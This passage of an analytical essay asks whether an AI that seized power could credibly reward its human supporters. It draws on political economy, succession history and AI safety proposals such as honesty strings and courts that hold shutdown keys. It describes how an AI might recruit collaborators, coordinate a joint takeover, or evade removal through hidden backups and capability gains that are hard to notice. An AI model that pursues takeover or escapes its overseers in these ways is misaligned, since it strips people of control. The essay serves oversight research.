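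Larger promises can also be harder to believe. Redwood Research, writing about offers from people to AIs, notes that a higher payment can make up for doubt, but an implausibly high one may reduce credibility. If the official saw a 10 per cent chance of receiving 1,000 coins but only a 0.5 per cent chance of receiving 10,000, the larger offer would be worth half as much to him. A buyer who accepts such poor odds also gives sellers no reason to stock sound cars. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not give up even a small quantity of resources to keep its word to people when it could lie.

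Some of their critics think that an AI might well spend a tiny fraction of its resources, perhaps a millionth or less, on what people want. Even that could be a fortune for a few hundred supporters. But the AI would have to care at least slightly about people or about keeping its word, so the dispute again depends on what training leads an AI to care about.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also advising humanity as a whole, while an AI ruler might need only a few people, such as the ten chip engineers in the earlier example. If those few believed its promise, everyone else's doubts would not stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows that such supporters would be unwise, but not that an AI would fail to find them. They also remark that people do not seem very hard to fool.

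Supporters would also compare the AI's promises with those of human institutions. Some writers on AI safety forums expect AIs to honour deals better than people do, because people are bad at coordinating and at keeping promises as a group. For example, a minister may make a promise sincerely, but parliament may refuse to fund it. A single AI could carry out its decisions more reliably, including a decision to cheat. Others on the forums reply that an AI seeking moderate power and peaceful coexistence would at first be hard to distinguish from one planning to take over.

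### When people are the ones making promises

People can still switch most AI systems off, so for now they are usually the stronger party. Several researchers have asked how an AI could believe people's promises, because they hope to pay AIs with hidden goals to reveal those goals or help with safety research. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* that people bidding for AIs' help start on "a similar footing" to rival AIs with a chance of taking power, because both find it hard to make credible promises.

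An AI has good reasons to doubt what people tell it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that developers select nearly everything a model sees and routinely put it in invented situations, and that no law forbids them from defrauding it. People have already made AIs many false promises. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000 that they never meant to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep their word to AIs, even though they do not expect a superintelligence to keep its word to people.

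Finnveden gives an example of how much such doubts might reduce the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources and have a 50 per cent chance of following through. The AI halves the value again because the evidence might be fake. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of all resources to the AI, which might still be enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success.

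One remedy is to involve a third party. Redwood Research proposes a foundation that would hold the AI's payment and whose trustees would be legally required to represent the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust mainly the foundation rather than the company. Nardo (2025) discusses a range of such legal arrangements in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, but has come to think that most of their credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises.

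Another remedy is to reserve a way of communicating in which people never lie. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes an "honesty string", a piece of text that a company would attach only to true statements and remove from its users' messages. He also wants companies to stop deceiving AIs about deals, and to compensate any AI that loses out by helping them. Forethought's draft policy adds records of every use of the string, quarterly reports by a compliance officer and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggests that a company could sign a contract to pay penalties for breaking the policy.

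Small deals may be easier to believe than grand ones. Redwood Research recommends paying an AI immediately when it can quickly show that it has done its part, which would also build a record of kept promises. *Beyond Control*, a summary of work by Salib and Goldstein, explains that AIs would have good reason to doubt a sweeping promise of rights, since people might abandon it once it became burdensome. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs and people could both gain from many small trades.

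### Which remedies survive when the AI is stronger

Most of these remedies work by giving someone outside the bargain power over the stronger party. This is possible for an AI company, which has to obey courts, but may not be for an AI ruler.

| Remedy | How it reassures a weaker AI | Whether it would reassure an AI ruler's supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent trustees | Courts can make them pay | Only if the ruler cannot reach the trustees or the money |
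| An honesty string with audits | Outsiders can expose a lie | Partly, if auditors can publish safely and supporters can punish lies |
| Compensation later | A company can save the AI and pay it once the facts are clear | Hardly, because it is one more promise to pay later |
| Expensive gestures, such as an endowment | A dishonest company would be less willing to bear the cost | Less, because a rich ruler can afford them even if it plans to cheat |
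| Immediate payment and small trades | The AI risks little in each deal | Yes, while the ruler still needs their work |
| A record of kept promises | It shows how people behave when they could cheat | Partly, since the ruler may be honest only with those who can check |

Whether the weaker party can believe a promise also depends on its access to information. One commenter on Nardo's proposal objects that an AI could not easily tell whether a company had really signed a contract or had faked the evidence. Nardo has no complete answer, but thinks that an AI working freely on the internet would be much harder to deceive than one that sees only heavily edited text. Supporters with their own sources of news would be harder to deceive than those who learned everything from the ruler. Human supporters would also have an advantage over today's AIs, because a ruler could not erase their memory of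 a failed negotiation and try again with different wording.

Finnveden argues that cheap promises are easier to believe, because a company may find it easier to keep one than to fake all the emails and recordings of it doing so. If the promise is expensive, faking the evidence may be easier. An AI ruler's supporters could apply the same test, but an AI might be able to fabricate convincing messages and video very cheaply. They would be safer trusting only payments they could check in person, such as food or medicine.

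Finnveden doubts that any such deal would help much with an AI that was very likely to take over, because people could not offer it enough. He is more optimistic about weaker AIs, which may learn from human writing that people have some moral inclination to keep their promises. This impression would be hard to fake. An AI ruler's supporters would have no comparable history, since no AI has yet ruled people and then stopped needing them.

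## The view that only a ruler who can be removed can be trusted

Supporters who cannot read a ruler's mind or rely on its record may still be safe if they can punish it for cheating them. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that successful leaders have always made themselves believable this way. He argues that a leader who wants power does better if his supporters can bring him down.

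The argument starts from the colonel's problem, that a leader who has already received a supporter's help may prefer not to pay for it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that an established ruler who stays alive will keep his supporters on, while Myerson asks what would make him do so.

### The price of a captain

Myerson imagines an island that brings its ruler a revenue of R a year. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, so a λ of 0.2 means one every five years on average. Each time, the ruler must win a battle or lose the island. Both sides fight with captains, who could be officers with troops or party organisers who deliver votes. If the ruler has n captains and the challenger has m, the ruler's chance of winning is:

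p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ)

The exponent s measures how much numbers matter. Equal forces always have an even chance. If s is 1.5, a side with twice as many captains as the other wins 74 per cent of the time.

Fighting costs each captain c, and everyone discounts the future at a rate of r a year. Suppose the ruler promises a captain y coins a year until the next challenger arrives. That income is worth y/(r + λ) today, and the captain gets it only if his side wins. He will therefore fight if p·y/(r + λ) is at least c, which makes the lowest pay he will accept:

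y = c(r + λ)/p

He can ignore whatever happens after the next challenger arrives, because at this rate of pay each new battle is worth exactly what it costs him.

In Myerson's example, R is 90 coins, r is 0.05, λ is 0.2, c is 5 coins and s is 1.5. A captain facing an equal force wants at least 2.5 coins a year. That income is worth 10 coins to him if his side wins, and an even chance of 10 coins just covers the 5 coins that fighting costs him.

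The ruler needs his captains only in battle. Between battles, he can collect revenue without their help. Myerson explains this with an example of two peasants who reach the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If each expects the other to accept the ruler's decision about whose harvest it is, each does best to accept it too, and the ruler can charge for deciding. Once he has won his battle, he is therefore tempted to stop paying his captains.

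### What happens when the ruler cheats one captain

An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he stops paying one, that captain withdraws his support, but the others never hear about it. Suppose he has promised each of his 30 captains 2.5 coins a year, and his rivals also have 30. Even on the eve of a battle, he would do better to keep only about 21 of them. But 21 captains have less than a 37 per cent chance of beating 30, so 2.5 coins would no longer be enough to get them to fight. The captains can foresee this and ask for more, and higher pay gives the ruler even more reason to drop some. In the example, an absolute ruler cannot keep any captains against rivals with more than about 12.

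The ruler can do better with a court, Myerson's term for a forum where supporters learn how he treats the others and can jointly abandon him. Kings regularly gathered their most important followers in one place, where one man's unexpected absence could warn the rest. A captain also has little reason to make a false complaint, because he would lose his own pay if it turned everyone against the ruler.

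A court is weak if its members can refuse to fight for a ruler who has cheated one of them but cannot remove him. A ruler who cheats keeps the whole revenue until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. That income is worth R/(r + λ), or 360 coins in the example. If he pays 30 captains a total of 75 coins a year, he has 15 coins a year left and an even chance of winning each battle, so his future is worth only 100 coins. He would rather cheat, so nobody will fight for him. A ruler with a weak court cannot recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 16 captains.

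A court is strong if the ruler falls as soon as it loses confidence in him. Cheating then gets him nothing, so he prefers the 100 coins he gets by paying. With strong courts, the example's competing leaders settle on 30 captains each and pay them 83 per cent of the revenue.

### How security weakens a promise

The weak court is the most useful case for thinking about an AI, because its human supporters might be able to stop helping it but not to switch it off. A ruler with a weak court will keep its bargain only if that is worth more than taking everything until the next challenge. Myerson shows that the share of its revenue it can credibly promise is therefore at most:

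p·λ/(r + λ)

The fraction λ/(r + λ) is the present value of one coin paid when the next challenger arrives. If challengers are rare, the ruler won't need its captains for a long time, so losing them hardly matters to it now. The same limit applies to absolute rulers, who have even less to fear from cheating.

The first row of the table uses the numbers from Myerson's example. The other three apply his formulas to invented numbers. All four assume the two sides are evenly matched, so p is one half.

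| Discount rate (r) | Challenges a year (λ) | Average time between challenges | Most a ruler can promise without a strong court | Share paid with a strong court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 years | 40% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 years | 8% | 77% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 100 years | 45% | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 4.5% | 76% |

Greater security cuts the believable share from 40 per cent to 8 per cent in the second row. Much greater patience raises it to 45 per cent in the third, and still greater security cuts it to 4.5 per cent in the fourth. The share depends on the ratio of r to λ, so a ruler that became ten times as patient and ten times as secure would be exactly as believable as before.

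Olson and Thompson expect a ruler with a long future to keep its bargains. But a long future can come from patience or from security, and in this model patience and security have opposite effects. A ruler that nobody could ever challenge would have a λ of zero and, without a strong court, could credibly promise nothing, however patient it was. With a strong court, the share hardly changes from row to row, because the captains can punish the ruler without waiting for a challenger.

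The formula assumes that a ruler without captains is certain to lose the next battle. An AI with its own defences might still have a chance of winning. Suppose it would win 50 per cent of battles with its captains and 40 per cent without them. If the other numbers in the first row stay the same, the most it could credibly promise would fall from 40 per cent of its revenue to about 12 per cent.

Myerson's captains, however, are useful only in battle. Engineers who run an AI's power stations can hurt it as soon as they stop work, so it has a reason to pay them even if no challenger is expected for a century. The limit applies best to people whom the AI needs only in emergencies, such as soldiers.

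### Why a leader would accept a court

A leader already in power would gain nothing by making himself easier to remove, but one still seeking power might. In the example, a leader without a strong court cannot recruit anyone against a rival with 30 captains, so his attempt to take power is worth nothing. With a strong court, he has an even chance of winning a position worth 100 coins, so his attempt is worth 50.

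The court also helps supporters find out whether others will join them. A band of six would refuse to fight 30 captains even if the leader offered them the whole revenue, because they would almost certainly lose. Myerson concludes that each captain's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. An AI seeking power would likewise have to persuade many people at about the same time, and they would be easier to persuade if they could see each other.

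Some rulers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, have abused their own courtiers and survived by making them too suspicious of each other to act together. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions who came to power because their early supporters misjudged them. Nobody who foresaw the terror, he reasons, would have helped these men to power. He adds that the Soviet elite obtained secure privileges after Stalin's death, which is closer to what his model predicts.

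Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal. The model shows what well-informed supporters would demand of a leader, but supporters are often badly informed. If an AI could persuade a few hundred people to trust it without a court, it would not need to offer them one.

### What changed for the English Crown's lenders

England after 1688 is the best-known case of a ruler who became more believable by accepting limits. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how earlier kings had broken their promises. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the money, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. He also offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he soon sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The courts gave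 little protection, because the king could dismiss judges who ruled against him.

James II made the worse mistake of turning on his own supporters after taking away much of the opposition's power in the 1680s. They then helped his opponents remove him in 1688. Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms, under which the Crown could no longer make laws, raise taxes or dismiss judges on its own authority. North and Weingast argue that the settlement lasted because Parliament had shown it could depose a king and because it now granted the Crown enough revenue to make breaking those terms less tempting.

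The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. It paid 14 per cent a year on its first long-term loans in the 1690s, but only 3 per cent by the 1730s. The king also benefited, because the loans paid for a war with France. Mechanick (2026) uses the case in *The paradox of power* to argue that a government can become more powerful by accepting limits on what it can do.

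The lenders also gained some of the protection a court would have given them. In 1694 the government invited subscribers to a large loan to form the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the Crown had stopped paying interest on its old loans, it would have lost the goodwill of those lenders, and the Bank would also have had to stop its own payments, making it hard for the Crown to use the money from a new loan.

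Later historians have questioned how much 1688 changed. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for four decades afterwards, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection of property.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 but changes the explanation. He argues that lenders who distrust a king mainly respond by lending him less, since charging him higher interest would give him a stronger reason to default. The amount of lending is therefore better evidence than the interest rate, and it rose abruptly. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and had £29.6 million of it by 1715. War explains some of the increase. But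 Parliament was still authorising loans worth 46 per cent of the Crown's yearly income in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended, compared with about 5 per cent under James II.

Cox doubts that the threat to depose the king mattered much, because carrying it out would have been dangerous and costly. Parliament relied more on limiting the king's guaranteed income. It granted William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to end 7 per cent of the Crown's income under James II and 69 per cent under William and Mary.

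Even this threat was hard to use in wartime, when cutting off the army's pay might have lost the war. Parliament gradually found a less damaging punishment: making the king dismiss ministers who had given him bad advice. If Cox is right, the all-or-nothing court in Myerson's model leaves out much of what makes a court effective, because supporters also need punishments mild enough that the ruler expects them to be used.

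### Constraints that give other people power

Many dictators have had parliaments, parties and constitutions that did not restrain them. Meng argues in *Accessing the state* (2019) that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite real power. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1965 to 1997, glorified his ruling party but purged members of the elite whenever he liked. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng contrasts constrained leaders with Guinea's president Sékou Touré, who governed without a prime minister or a defence minister for more than half his time in office. A defence minister can build his own following and give anyone who wants to remove the leader someone to rally around.

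Leaders create such rivals when they are too weak to survive otherwise. In Meng's model, a leader and an elite divide a country's revenue in each of two periods. Suppose the revenue is 100 coins a year, a rebellion would destroy a tenth of the remaining revenue, and the elite has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it rebels now. Rebelling is then worth 144 coins to the elite. The leader can offer all of this year's 100 coins, but next year the elite will probably be weaker. If it expects its chance of winning to fall to 40 per cent, it can count on only about 36 coins next year, for a total of 136. The leader cannot close the gap by promising more, because the elite knows that next year he will pay only what he has to.

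He can close the gap by making the elite stronger. If he appoints one of its members defence minister, and this raises the elite's expected chance next year to 49 per cent, the elite can count on about 44 coins and will accept the offer. A leader who starts out strong has no such gap, so he does not share power.

A ruler can pay supporters generously and still give them no way to enforce the arrangement. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) therefore distinguishes between sharing money and sharing power. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs, but the jobs do not help them resist if the government takes the benefits away. The paper makes the same point about the rewards in selectorate theory, because being in the ruler's coalition one year gives a supporter no means of staying in it the next. This is a problem for the view that supporters would stay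 loyal to an AI because it cannot die. That view uses selectorate theory to show how much a secure place in the coalition is worth, but does not explain what would force the AI to keep anyone in it.

Bribery or violence can also strip supporters of their power. In Sudan, the army agreed a constitutional charter with civilian leaders in 2019 and overturned it in a coup in 2021. Bandeira's *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) argues that punishing a leader after he breaks the rules is not enough to restrain him. In its model, legislators resist the leader because one of them might replace him, and the voting rule determines how many he has to bribe or repress. In a legislature of 100, if he needs every vote, one opponent can block him, so he has to repress only that person. If he needs one vote, he has to bribe only one legislator. If he needs a majority, he has to bribe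 51 or repress 50.

### What a court for an AI would have to control

An AI could easily become an absolute ruler in Myerson's sense. It could talk privately with each supporter, and none of them would know what it had promised the others or whether it had paid them. To form a court, supporters would need a way to meet or exchange messages that the AI did not run, because otherwise it could alter their messages or impersonate their colleagues. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counted as cheating, or the AI could present each broken promise as a private dispute with one difficult supporter.

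The court would be strong only if its members controlled something the AI could not do without. This might be the electricity for its data centres, if the AI could not run anywhere else. The members would also need another way to do the AI's work, because they might put up with a great deal of cheating before switching it off if doing so would stop hospitals and food deliveries. Another AI system, or a human administration that had kept in practice, would make their threat to switch it off more believable.

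They could also copy the English Parliament's short grants of revenue. Suppose the AI's right to use a group of data centres expired every six months unless the court renewed it. An unhappy court could let one licence lapse without removing the AI altogether, so the AI's supporters would not have to organise a revolt each time they had a complaint.

The number of people who had to agree on a shutdown would matter, as it does in Bandeira's legislature. Suppose nine people held keys. If all nine had to use them, the AI could save itself by bribing or frightening one person. If any one of them could shut it down alone, a single member could extort favours from it, or a rival could buy one key. If five had to agree, the AI would have to win over five people to prevent a shutdown, and anyone who wanted to remove it unfairly would also have to win over five.

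A court protects its own members but not necessarily anyone else. Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Ten engineers who could switch off an AI might make it keep its promises to them while it broke those it made to everyone else. They could treat a breach of a public constitution as if the AI had cheated one of them, but the model doesn't require them to.

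The members of a small court might want to keep others out. When the captains in Myerson's example run the island themselves and share its revenue equally, they settle on 18 members instead of 30, although this makes them weaker in battle. If the public relied on a small court to restrain an AI, it would have to trust the court as well.

Like Myerson's leaders, an AI seeking power might accept a court because it would otherwise struggle to recruit supporters. If supporters could read its program and prove that it would pay them, they would have less need of the power to remove it. Until such proof is possible, a court is useful because its members need to know only whether the AI has paid and whether they can still remove it, not what it wants.

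### Bargaining power after a takeover

Some AI safety researchers expect AIs to reason the same way about each other. If several AIs planned a takeover together, each would have to worry that the others would betray it afterwards. These researchers think the AIs would try to give each of them some bargaining power, so that none had to rely on another's promise. For example, one might control the chip factories while another controlled the power stations that the factories needed. If this were very difficult to arrange, a joint takeover would be less likely.

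This could give people an advantage when they compete for an AI's help. They can back an offer with laws and contracts, while an AI that is openly planning to break the law cannot ask a court to enforce its deals. People would have more trouble giving an AI power of its own, such as legal rights that nobody would reverse or weapons to defend its share. A few individuals could not easily grant these, so they would probably need a government's support.

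A person who helped an AI take power would have the same problem as the other AIs. An officer who handed over control of his troops would then have nothing to bargain with. He would be in a much better position if he kept control of something the AI still needed and could not soon replace.

### Whether the court would last as the AI grew stronger

In Meng's model, a weak leader's concessions last because they make other people more powerful. But an AI might accept a court while it was weak and later become too powerful for it to remove. Myerson assumes that a strong court always removes a ruler who cheats, and his example can be used to test how much that matters. Keeping the bargain is worth 100 coins to the ruler, while taking all the revenue until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. The ruler therefore gains by cheating if its chance of surviving the court's attempt to remove it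 is above 28 per cent. If defeating the court would also end all future challenges, the ruler could keep 90 coins a year for ever, which is worth 1,800 coins, and a 6 per cent chance of surviving would be enough.

The court would therefore have to be very reliable for as long as the AI owed its members anything. If they expected to lose control of it in five years, they would be foolish to accept a ten-year pension. They might insist on being paid within the five years, but an AI with little revenue at the start might not be able to afford that.

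A court with real power can also make the ruler feel less safe. Meng and colleagues argue that people who can enforce a bargain may also be able to overthrow a ruler who has kept it. In their view, a ruler will share power only if the other side is willing not to overthrow him in return. An AI that expected its court to remove it anyway would have no reason to keep its promises and a strong reason to escape the court's control. The court's members would have to refrain for years from removing an AI that kept its promises, perhaps while other AI developers offered them money to replace it.

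England's Bill of Rights of 1689 banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, to keep the king from becoming stronger than Parliament. As Cox explains, a king who meant to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early in his preparations, giving his opponents time to organise. North and Weingast think the revolt against Charles I in the 1640s would probably have failed if he had had a standing army.

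A court could similarly forbid an AI to build its own power stations, chip factories or military robots without permission. These take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so members would have some warning. But an AI might become more capable through better software on the same machines, which would be much harder to notice. The members would also often be tempted to give permission, because a more productive AI would bring in more revenue and, if Myerson's example applies, most of that revenue would go to them.

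## Whether copies and later versions would honour the promise

The system due to reward an AI ruler's supporters may not be the one that made the promise. By September, the operators might have restored the AI from a backup, started a thousand more copies of it or replaced it with a more capable version. The colonel would be like a courtier whose king has died, hoping the new king will honour the old one's word. European monarchies faced this problem for centuries, and most settled on a solution that relied on sons being a generation younger than their fathers.

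### The heir a ruler needs and fears

Most of a ruler's supporters would rather keep what they have than fight for the throne, since whoever wins will probably get rid of the losers. But they can keep it after the ruler's death only if they agree on who comes next. Without an obvious heir, each has to prepare for a struggle in case the others are doing so. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. The problem can bring down a ruler long before he would have died, because the first person to stage a coup gives everyone else someone to unite behind. Rush observes in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the expected succession crisis influences a dictator's rule well before it arrives.

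Naming an heir creates a different danger, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1952 as the crown-prince problem. The heir gains power when the ruler dies, so he has a motive to hasten the death, and his position attracts followers who can help. Elizabeth I of England refused to name a successor for this reason. In an essay for Oxford University Press, the political scientist Jørgen Møller quotes her complaint to the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked their present government and looked to the next in line.

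Keeping the heir weak is only a partial answer. *Last step to the throne*, a game-theory paper, points out that an heir who has built some power can take over more smoothly. An heir can also protect the ruler by standing in the way of other challengers, according to *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, though he is a dangerous threat himself. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) argue that rulers therefore name a successor only when they can still remove him, and report that records of 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011 support this.

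The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that a ruler is safest with an heir much younger than himself. Suppose the throne is worth 10 coins a year, a coup has an even chance of success, and a plotter who fails dies. The king is 50, and everyone expects to live to 70. His son, aged 25, will reign for 25 years if he waits, which is worth 250 coins. A coup today would give him an even chance of reigning for 45 years, worth 225 coins on average, so he waits. The king's brother, aged 45, would reign for only five years if he waited, worth 50 coins, while a coup is worth 125 on average, so he has good reason to attempt one.

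Waiting is worth more to the son than a coup only if he is patient as well as young. If his discount factor β is 0.95 a year, waiting is worth about 52 coins to him and a coup about 90. Affection for his father or a comfortable life as a prince might still keep him from attempting a coup.

### What happened to 961 monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. In elective monarchies, the nobles chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in Slavic countries, the crown passed to the king's next-oldest brother before any of his sons. The researchers counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

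| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

After allowing for changes over time, Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that a monarch under primogeniture had a 75 per cent lower risk of being deposed at any given point in his reign than an elected monarch. The risk under agnatic seniority was about twice as high as under election. When they also accounted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the risk under primogeniture was 63 per cent lower than under election, and the difference between seniority and election was no longer statistically significant. They also made comparisons within the same country,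 which rely on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. In these comparisons, the risk was 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, and the risk under seniority was about 2.6 times that under election.

Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is better off with no clear heir than with one of his own age. But the comparison is partly circular, because a brother who seizes the throne becomes the successor by doing so.

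It is also possible that strong kings were the ones able to impose primogeniture, in which case their strength might explain their safety. The researchers counted a succession law as in force only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year, so their results leave out laws that failed at once.

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* offers better evidence about cause and effect. It uses the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states, since the timing of these deaths is unlikely to depend on how secure the throne was. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less where the crown was hereditary. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell brought this work together in *The Politics of Succession* (2022). In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell summarise the book's findings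 that, across 27 monarchies, primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at succession, fewer coups, and longer reigns and dynasties.

Primogeniture produced worse kings because it ignored talent and sometimes put a child on the throne. Henry III became king of England in 1216 at the age of nine, and his regent had to fight a civil war on his behalf. Elites seem to have accepted such rulers because they could predict who would rule next. An AI ruler's supporters might likewise prefer a predictable successor to a more capable one.

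### Succession in modern autocracies

Today's monarchies show a similar pattern, though the numbers are small. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at 44 monarchs in nine absolute monarchies since the start of the twentieth century. Royal relatives and other members of the elite removed none of the 11 who ruled Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which practise primogeniture, but 11 of the 33 in the other six states, including at least one in each.

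Most dictators have no hereditary title to pass on. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a 2007 study by Jason Brownlee, who found that elites tend to accept a dictator's son when the dictator came before his party. They then have no tested way of choosing anyone else and prefer the son to an open struggle for power. Where the party is older than the dictator, it usually has its own way of choosing a leader, and sons rarely inherit.

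Most regimes survive a leader's death in office, including 87 per cent of those in the study by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, though Møller writes that many dictatorships do not survive the death of their first leader. In the same study, only 43 per cent of regimes were intact a year after a leader lost power in any other way, such as a coup or civil war, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Even among personalist dictatorships, where one man dominates the party and the army, about 80 per cent survive a leader's death in office, according to a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). These rulers had often spent decades removing rivals, so their regimes may have been unusually secure. Formal succession rules do not always explain why a regime survives. Uzbekistan's constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over when Karimov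 died, but the prime minister did so without trouble, as Good Authority notes.

A regime can survive even when some of its supporters do not. The Soviet system outlived Stalin, but his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, was shot within a year of Stalin's death. The promise to the colonel is personal, so he cares less about whether the government survives than about whether it will still keep that promise. An AI could break it even if the AI's institutions lasted for centuries.

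### How an office keeps a dead man's promises

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that because every ruler dies, people need to give the state an "artificial eternity of life", which he called the right of succession. Without it, they would return to war each time a ruler died. Lawyers and theologians developed a related idea, which the historian Ernst Kantorowicz traced in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). They held that the king had a natural body that died and a political body that did not, so the Crown continued without a break when a king died.

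State debts and companies work in much the same way. The promise binds an office or an organisation, so the person who made it need not be there to keep it. William III died in 1702, but the English government still owed the people who had lent it money in the 1690s. When a company's director dies, the company still has to pay its suppliers.

Other people make these arrangements credible. Parliament had reasons to make sure the government's lenders were paid, and a court can seize the property of a company that defaults. A new ruler may also want to borrow, which is harder after repudiating the last ruler's debts. If nobody can punish a default and the new ruler needs nothing from the creditors, the fact that the office outlives its holder gives them no assurance of being paid.

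The colonel could ask for a promise from the government, whichever program is running it. He would need a record of the debt and a rule for deciding which system now holds the office. He would also need a way to make that system pay, such as the court Myerson describes. How much this protects him depends on what replaces the AI that made the promise.

### An identical backup

Restoring an AI from a backup is more like a ruler recovering from illness than like a succession. The restored system has the goals the original had when the operators made the backup. If the original would have paid the colonel at that point, the restored system probably would too.

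A restored backup might not know that it owed the colonel anything. If the operators saved the backup in January and the AI made its promise in March, the backup would have no memory of the promise. It would also have reason to doubt the colonel, since anyone could claim that the old system had promised him a ministry. A signed record would solve this easily. The AI could sign each promise with a secret key, and the colonel could keep his copy somewhere the AI could not alter it.

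Keeping an AI's goals fixed can make it more likely to forget its promises. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software copies of human brains, whose values might change with experience. He suggests replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. An AI ruler could use this method to prevent its values from drifting, but each replacement would have no memory of what the previous copy had promised. A dishonest ruler could exploit this by making promises freely and letting its replacement sincerely deny any knowledge of them.

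A backup in storage cannot plot against the original, but someone who holds it could start it up. Suppose a faction ran a backup from January on its own machines and announced that this was the true ruler. Supporters would face two claimants with the same history and manner, and neither would be the elder. They would struggle to unite behind one unless they had agreed on a rule beforehand, for example that the ruler is whichever copy the court recognises.

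Backups make an AI more likely to be around to pay its supporters, but they also make it harder to remove, which can leave it with less reason to pay them. In Myerson's example, a ruler gains by cheating if its chance of surviving the court's attempt to remove it is above 28 per cent. Suppose the court has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each hidden backup, and one surviving backup would be enough to restore the AI to power. With three backups, the AI's chance of surviving is 27 per cent, but with four it is 34 per cent, so the AI gains by cheating.

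### Many copies running at once

An AI ruler might run thousands of copies of itself, with one supervising the power stations while another negotiated with the army. Whether these copies would fight each other for power depends on whether each copy's goals are about itself in particular.

Suppose the government has 1,000 coins a year, and all the copies want as much forest as possible, no matter who plants it. The copy in charge already spends everything on trees. Another copy that seized power would do the same, but if the fight destroyed 100 coins, only 900 would be left for trees, so no copy has a reason to attempt a coup. Now suppose each copy instead wants to control the money itself, and a coup has an even chance of success. A copy that controls nothing would gain 450 coins on average by attempting one, so it will try unless the punishment for failure is severe.

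Shulman expects groups of copies of the first kind to be very successful. Their members would accept deletion for the shared aim and could act together without laws to control them. He also shows how such a group might arise from a selfish mind. If the mind makes two copies of itself and cares equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks that self-referential goals are more likely. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, because a system that earned a reward whenever anyone made a paper clip would learn very little. An AI trained this way may come to want to make paper clips itself, and a copy with the same desire would compete with it. This is plausible but not conclusive. Developers often run many copies of a model during training and use all their results to update one shared set of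 weights, so the model may never learn to favour one copy over another. An AI rewarded for its own work also will not necessarily care who does the work later.

Copies with the same impersonal goal could still come into conflict over how to achieve it. Suppose one copy thinks the copy in charge is wasting 300 of its 1,000 coins on bad soil. By its estimate, a coup that cost 100 coins and had an even chance of success would leave an average of 750 coins' worth of useful planting, compared with 700 if it did nothing. To avoid this, the copies would have to share information and agree on how to settle disputes, as people in a government do. Salib points out that large organisations often end up doing things that few of their members want.

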